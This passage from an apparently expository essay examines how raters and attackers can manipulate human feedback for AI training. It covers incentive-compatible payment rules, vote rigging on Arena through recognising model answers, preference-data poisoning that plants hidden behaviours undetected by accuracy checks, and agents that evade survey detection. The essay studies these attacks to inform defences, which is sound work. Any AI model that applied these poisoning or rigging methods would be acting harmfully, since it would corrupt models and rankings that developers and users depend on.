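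How the developer uses the scores explains the apparent conflict between this result and the Borda example, where B's supporters gained by saying that C beats A. Suppose one of those supporters values B at 1, A at 0.8 and C at 0. If the model mixes its answers in line with the votes, a false vote for C replaces some of the A answers with C, which makes the rater worse off. If the model always gives the highest-scoring answer, it never gives C, so the false vote doesn't hurt the rater and may help B win.

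A developer who trains hard on the reward, with only a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model, gets closer to picking a single winner and gives raters more reason to lie. The proof also assumes that people value known features in a linear way and that training uses the same mix of prompts that the finished product receives.

Even when the result applies, the model may serve people badly. If nine raters gain 0.1 from an answer and the tenth loses 10, following a random rater produces that answer 90% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how far such a rule can fall short of the best result. This is possible because harm has a negative value in their measure, while the $1/k$ calculation has no negative values.

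### Charging raters for their influence

Payments can make honesty the best strategy while still producing the best total result for the group. The standard method, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, charges each person for the loss that their report causes to others.

Suppose three raters choose between two versions of a model. Version A is worth \$5 to rater 1. Version B is worth \$3 to rater 2 and \$4 to rater 3. B has the higher total, so the developer chooses it. Without rater 2, A would have won by \$5 to \$4, so rater 2 pays the difference of \$1. Without rater 3, A would have won by \$5 to \$3, so rater 3 pays \$2. Rater 1 didn't change the result and pays nothing. If rater 1 had claimed that A was worth \$8, A would have won, but rater 1 would have owed \$7 for something worth \$5.

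Park and colleagues adapt this idea to raters who report probabilities. In their example, the developer takes the lowest probability that anyone gives each answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1. One rater thinks answer A has a 60% chance of being better, and everyone else thinks it has a 20% chance. If they all report honestly, the result is 33%. By reporting about 87% instead, the lone rater can move the result to 60%, their own estimate, however many other raters there are.

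In their payment scheme, the developer chooses the combined opinion with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports. Each rater then pays for the extra distance their report imposes on the others. Honest reporting is best for each rater whatever the others do, provided that raters care only about this payment and how far the combined opinion is from their own.

But the developer would have to know how raters weigh money against influence, and it would have to charge people it normally pays. A fixed fee paid to raters could cover the charges without changing their incentives. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the costs through taxes, or that an AI company could adjust its payments to individual raters. Hao and Duan object that such billing is complicated.

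The charges can also take a lot of computation, because the developer needs to know what would have happened without each rater. That is easy to work out when the developer is combining a few probabilities, but for a whole language model it could mean an extra training run per rater.

VCG is also vulnerable to collusion. Suppose version B is worth only \$1 each to raters 2 and 3, but both claim \$10. B wins, and neither rater pays anything, because either claim alone would have been enough for B to win. Even without collusion, the result favours people willing to pay more, which is hard to defend when the question is how a chatbot should discuss politics.

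People may also find it hard to put a price on a model's behaviour. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) instead estimate each person's costs from comparisons and use the estimates to calculate VCG payments. The most anyone can gain by misreporting shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of comparisons per person.

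They tested this on a simulated electricity market where households are paid to adjust their energy use. With 1,000 comparisons each, a household that overstated its costs gained at most 0.03. When the planner instead paid households their estimated costs, it gained up to 0.22 by overstating. The simulation didn't involve AI outputs, and the method still has VCG's other problems, including that the planner can lose money.

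### When raters can watch the model change

Kleine Buening and colleagues' results concern a single batch of comparisons. Hao and Duan point out that raters who take part repeatedly have more opportunity to misreport, partly because they can learn from the results.

In the first example, the rater whose ideal was 6 could get exactly that result by reporting 10, but in a single round they would have to guess the other scores. If the developer announces the mean of 5.2 after the first round, the rater only needs to know that there are five raters. They can then work out that raising the mean by 0.8, to 6, takes four extra points (5 × 0.8).

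The others can respond in the same way. If all five keep adjusting, their reports can settle at 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10, and at that point nobody can bring the mean closer to their ideal. The mean is then 5, which happens to equal the median of their ideal scores. But the developer's data show people at opposite extremes, although most of them held moderate views.

In a large collection, one person's effect on the model would be hard to notice among everything else that changed. The risk is greater with a small expert panel, or with a company that supplies a large share of the judgements and can compare the model before and after.

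Repeated rounds can also undermine a rule that is strategyproof in each round. Suppose three raters choose between models A and B by majority vote, and the winner then faces model C. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof on its own. But suppose the raters have these preferences:

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
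| 3 | C | A | B |

If everyone votes honestly, A beats B and then loses to C, which is rater 1's last choice. If rater 1 instead votes for B, their second choice, over A, their first, B wins the first round and then beats C.

Iterated RLHF creates the same opportunity because early judgements shape the model whose outputs raters will judge later. None of the strategyproofness results for RLHF described here covers this case.

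Landolt and colleagues' version for several rounds avoids the problem by choosing questions without regard to earlier answers. It alternates between asking questions for a fixed payment and using the results for longer and longer periods. Over $T$ rounds, the total gain from misreporting grows no faster than about $T^{2/3}$, even if people change tactics along the way. Halving the bound on the average gain takes about eight times as many rounds. The proof assumes that people's preferences stay the same throughout.

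A developer who followed this approach would lose much of the benefit of iterated RLHF, which comes from judging the latest model's outputs. The developer can instead make misreporting harder to plan by hiding interim results and using different raters in each round. These precautions don't remove the motive to misreport, and the developer can't hide the model from raters who also use it.

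## Manipulation and low effort in real collections

Most evidence of deliberate manipulation comes from researchers who attacked their own copy of a system or simulated an attack on old data. The evidence of low effort is more direct, because companies have paid for spam and many raters have admitted giving their work to a chatbot.

### Vote rigging on public rankings

Anyone who wants to promote a model on Arena first has to recognise its answers, because the site hides the models' names until after the vote. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) showed that this is fairly easy. With suitable prompts, a simple program that used only the words in an answer could tell a chosen model from the others more than 95% of the time.

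They then simulated attacks on a copy of the ranking built from about 1.7 million real votes. The attacker votes only when the target model seems to be one of the two being compared, which happens for few prompts.

| Change in rank | Dishonest votes | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 3rd to 2nd | 903 | 60,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

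Huang and colleagues write that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but their results include exceptions. Raising the fourth-ranked model to third took 1,236 votes, and pushing the third-ranked model down to fourth took 3,125. The third-ranked model already had 77,509 votes, about four times as many as the models on either side of it, so each new vote changed its score less.

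Without defences, the attack would cost about \$440, almost all of it for building the program that recognises the model. If the site ignored repeated prompts, the attacker would need to prepare a new one each time, at about \$2.20 per prompt. The 206,000 prompts needed to go from fifth to first would cost roughly \$450,000.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient attack. In a Bradley–Terry ranking, a vote between two models also affects the scores of others. If A loses to B, for example, other models' wins over A count for slightly less. An attacker can therefore help a model by voting on pairs that don't include it. In simulations with 20,000 dishonest votes, this raised the chosen model by about 10 places, compared with four when the attacker voted only on pairs that included the model. Hundreds of votes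 are enough according to the abstract, but these main results come from simulations that used far more and in which the attacker always knew which models wrote the answers. In a more realistic test with 25 models, the average gain was three to five places.

Arena has collected far more votes since then, but a new model still starts with few. In September 2025 the site, then called LMArena, published a policy under which a model could join the ranking after as few as 1,000 votes (LMArena, 2025). Suppose a model has won half of its first 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents. Another 50 wins would raise its score by about 17 points on the chess scale. In late November 2026, only 26 points separated first place from tenth. After 20,000 votes, the same 50 wins would add less than one point. The site also shows a model more often while its score is uncertain, so an attacker would encounter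 a new model more often.

### Defences and the operator's reply

When Huang and colleagues reported the weakness in August 2024, Arena already had bot protection, limits on each user's activity and checks for suspicious voting. It worked with them and began to add logins and further tests to block automated voting. These measures make extra accounts harder to obtain, which matters because a ranking counts each account as a different person.

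Other defences work less well. Min and colleagues simulated a rule that suspends users who keep casting the same vote. It removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack, but a more careful attacker can easily avoid it. They also tried discarding surprising results. The strictest version ignored every win by a model with less than a 30% chance of winning, but the more efficient attack still gained six or seven places. This filter would also discard honest votes for a weak model that gave an unusually good answer.

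In January 2025, Arena's operators wrote in a note in Huang and colleagues' paper that they were not aware of any attempts to manipulate the ranking, though they may have missed some. People who bet on the ranking have a motive to manipulate it. Struct lists a betting market on which company would lead at the end of November 2025, with 1,302 traders and a volume of \$514,000. The operator can't see which voters have placed bets, which undermines the assumption that raters' interests are of a known kind. One anonymous person claimed online to have rigged votes for betting profits, but the claim is disputed.

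Rankings of image models have a similar weakness. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) reports identifying which of 22 models made an image with about 85% accuracy, for around \$5.40 per image. This was also a demonstration by researchers, so it doesn't show that anyone has rigged such a ranking.

Careless votes may be a more common problem. Surge AI, a company that sells human judgements, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The company has a commercial reason to criticise free votes, and the visitor who voted for that answer may really have preferred it.

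Selective testing by developers can distort a ranking even if every vote is honest. Researchers at Cohere, an AI company, reported that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model on Arena, which lets a developer publish only the best result. Arena replied that any developer may do this. It said the advantage is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, then disappears as new votes arrive.

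### Sabotage and poisoned labels

Some raters try to make a model worse. In Cox (2026), *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a contractor who had worked on several companies' models said they sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes picked the worst one on purpose. The contractor felt they were "getting paid to make AI worse" but doubted that these choices made much difference, according to a longer quotation in International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

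This rater doesn't fit the models of self-interest described earlier, because they aren't misreporting to earn a bonus or to move the model towards their own taste. The doubt about the effect is reasonable, though. If the true reward gap between two answers is 1 and 1% of verdicts come from people who always choose the worse answer, a developer would still infer a gap of 0.96.

An attacker who concentrates on one subject can do much more with the same number of verdicts. Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons, and one answer recommends a particular brand in only 50 of them. If someone adds 300 false comparisons in favour of that brand, the false comparisons outnumber the honest ones involving the brand by six to one, but make up only 0.3% of the data. This is called data poisoning. Like the rater who exploited rhyme in the earlier example, the attacker uses a feature that honest raters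 have said little about.

*SAFER* (2025) summarises two experiments from 2024 in which researchers manipulated models by corrupting a small share of the data. In one, poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to plant a hidden harmful behaviour in a model trained by direct preference optimization. In the other, the researchers reversed 0.3% of the preference labels. In a collection the size of Llama 2's, with 1.4 million new comparisons, these shares would be 7,000 and 4,200 comparisons. One rater who gave 1,000 verdicts a week could produce 4,200 in about a month.

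However, the experiment that reversed 0.3% of labels used a method to pick the most damaging ones. An ordinary rater sees only the items the developer assigns and wouldn't know which matter most. It is also uncertain whether the same percentages apply to a collection that large. These experiments show what an attacker with good access could do, but none of them involved catching an attacker in a real collection.

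Poisoning is hard to notice by checking a reward model's overall accuracy. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) poisoned preference data so that a model would mention a chosen name in a positive or negative way. The poisoned reward models predicted ordinary preferences about as well as clean ones did. A developer is more likely to find the problem by looking for subjects on which a few accounts supplied most of the verdicts, but that check relies on each account belonging to a different person.

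Ratings from a chatbot's users could create the same vulnerability if the developer pools them to train the model that everyone receives. A few users might supply most of the ratings on an obscure subject, and the developer hasn't hired them or tested their work. The number of false ratings needed depends on how the developer filters and weights ratings, so the 0.3% and 0.5% figures might not apply.

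### Raters who answer with AI

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made the best-known early estimate of how many crowd workers use language models, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise text, and estimated from typing patterns and an AI-text classifier that 33% to 46% of them used a language model. Summarising is easy to give to a chatbot, so the figure is not a good guide to other tasks.

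Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, measured the behaviour more directly. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched them with 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT to help with a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions. The rate did not rise over the period.

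The top 5% of workers produced 64% of the assisted submissions, and removing them would have cut the overall rate from 1% to 0.4%. A developer would therefore gain more from checking each worker's record across many tasks than from examining single answers, if it could identify these workers in time.

The finding is relevant to raters because about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, but Prolific's detector checks only free text. Workers also risked little by using AI, since they were paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and instructions known to forbid AI.

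The true rate could be higher, because 76.5% of these workers also used another AI service more than once a month, and Sehgal and colleagues couldn't see those conversations. It could also be lower, because people who use ChatGPT every week probably rely on it more than other workers do.

Workers' use of AI to answer surveys seems to depend heavily on the platform. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave the same short survey to workers on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They flagged fewer than 10% of workers on Prolific for using AI in at least one written answer, and about 84% on Mechanical Turk. They inferred AI use mainly from signs such as copying and pasting, so they couldn't be certain who had used it, and each version of the survey had only about 50 people. None of the 50 Prolific workers asked to avoid AI appeared to use it. On Mechanical Turk,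 disabling copy and paste lowered the quality of the answers.

Two raters who use the same chatbot are in effect giving one opinion, so these rates affect whether we can assume that raters are independent. If 1% of verdicts come from a chatbot, and one rater's use is unrelated to another's, both verdicts on an item will come from a chatbot in one case in 10,000. At 84%, this would happen in about 70% of cases.

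Payment rules may encourage AI use. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment rule, more accurate raters can earn more, so raters who are less accurate than a chatbot may earn more by copying it than by reading carefully. Gold questions also reward this copying. In most models of careless raters, a rater who makes no effort answers at random, which is no longer a safe assumption.

The developer might not mind getting a more accurate verdict on a factual question from a rater who used a chatbot, although it could have asked the chatbot directly for much less money. But the chatbot's answer is useless when the question is about the rater's own preference. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 55% of assisted submissions included AI help with a subjective or personal response.

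### Contractors who train commercial models

No comparable measurement exists for the companies that supply judgements to AI developers, but some contractors have given first-hand accounts. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom said that people had been let go for using AI. One said that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands. According to an internal document, some projects had more than 10,000 contractors, so even a low rate of AI use would affect many judgements. Mercor, which employed two of the three contractors, told Cox that it forbids using language models and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

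Detection depends mostly on human judgement. OpenAI's reviewers, who check other contractors' work, are told not to use AI detectors because these are unreliable. They look at the overall pattern, including repetitive words and work finished unusually fast. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a report on interviews by New Scientist, also describes a tool that takes screenshots of workers' computers at random moments. One worker told New Scientist that only the most careless people get caught. If so, the number of dismissals understates the problem.

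Researchers who collect text from crowd workers also rely on what they happen to notice. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 such researchers said they had seen AI-written answers. They typically recognised these answers by style, so they would have missed well-disguised ones and may have counted some that people wrote themselves.

### Automated respondents

A person who consults a chatbot still has to do each task, but an AI agent could complete tasks alone, and one person could run many agents under different accounts. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that gave coherent, plausible survey answers and avoided detection. The study showed that such an attack was possible, but not how often it occurred.

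A study found little sign of AI chatbots answering online surveys, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). A detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor understanding, while AI chatbots given the same survey did better than people. The researchers concluded that the flagged responses probably came from older, simpler bots.

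Prolific paid for that study and built the tool, which in a test correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. Westwood objected that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't let them use the tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood's warnings overstate the problem, but one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Sehgal and colleagues' low figure for AI help came from chat records instead. It covers people who consult a chatbot and wouldn't reveal an AI agent working on its own.

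Checks can still filter out some AI agents. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test in which 98% of people recruited through Prolific passed a video-based check, compared with 17% of agents. That gap may narrow as agents improve.

### Spam and traded accounts

The largest reported case of spam in AI training concerns Scale AI's work for Google. Futurism, summarising an investigation by the magazine Inc., reports that between March 2023 and April 2024 a programme meant to employ experts received large amounts of gibberish, false information and GPT-written text, and that many of the people who submitted it were still paid. Scale AI denies the report, according to the news aggregator Allmind. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes spreadsheets that labelled named people "low quality" or "cheating", so the company at least suspected some of its contractors.

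Another kind of fraud is misrepresenting who does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in accounts for annotation platforms. The owner of an American or European account can hire someone in another country to do the tasks, and the two share the pay. AlgorithmWatch found advertisements and a messaging group for such accounts, but these don't show how common the practice is.

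If an account's owner passes the entry test and hands the account to someone else, the account's record is poor evidence about the new worker, but the developer still gives that worker the weight the owner earned. A developer that wanted American or European opinions may also be collecting opinions from people elsewhere.

One person with several accounts is a greater danger to an aggregation rule than a dishonest rater with only one. The median of five scores resists a single dishonest rater, but a person who controls three of the five accounts can set it to any value. Xu and Malkin found that about 41% of their participants on Mechanical Turk had closely related internet addresses. Some of those may have been different people on a shared network, but developers still have reason to doubt that every account there belongs to a separate person.

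### Pay, deadlines and effort

Workers who use AI against the rules often blame their conditions. One worker interviewed by New Scientist said that companies wanting good data should offer good contracts, instead of low pay and projects that end without warning. Another started using a chatbot to check work against the guidelines, because they feared that a mistake would lose them the income, and later used it for most tasks. In that case, strict penalties for errors seem to have led to the behaviour that the company wanted to prevent.

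Unpaid time can make the real wage much lower than the advertised one. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a British worker who earned \$15 an hour but was not paid for the 12 of his first 48 hours that he spent on training, so he averaged about \$11 an hour. Under such terms, time spent reading the guidelines carefully lowers a worker's hourly pay.

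Deadlines can have the same effect. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications specialist describes a client that sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay when workers took longer. If a careful judgement takes 12 minutes and the limit is 10, the rater earns nothing for it. A bonus for accuracy can't correct this unless it also pays for work that ran over the limit.

Higher pay alone may not solve the problem. International Business Times reports rates above \$50 an hour on some assignments in OpenAI's wider feedback work, where contractors have also lost their jobs for using AI. On Prolific, Sehgal and colleagues found that AI use was more likely in better-paid tasks, even after accounting for task length. Those tasks may be harder, so this doesn't show that raising pay encourages AI use. It does suggest that developers should test a change in pay or deadlines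 on a random group of raters before relying on it.

### Which threats are common

Low effort is the threat the evidence shows to be common, although it ranges from about 1% of submissions on one platform to most participants in a small test on another. People also trade and share accounts, but nobody has measured how often. Attempts to steer a ranking or a trained model remain mostly hypothetical, apart from isolated reports such as that of the contractor who picked the worst answers.

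This difference partly reflects the fact that low effort is easier to detect than manipulation. A reviewer can recognise gibberish, but a successfully poisoned reward model passes the usual tests. A developer can therefore aim most of its checks at low effort, but should still limit how much any one person, supplier or group of linked accounts can contribute on a single subject.
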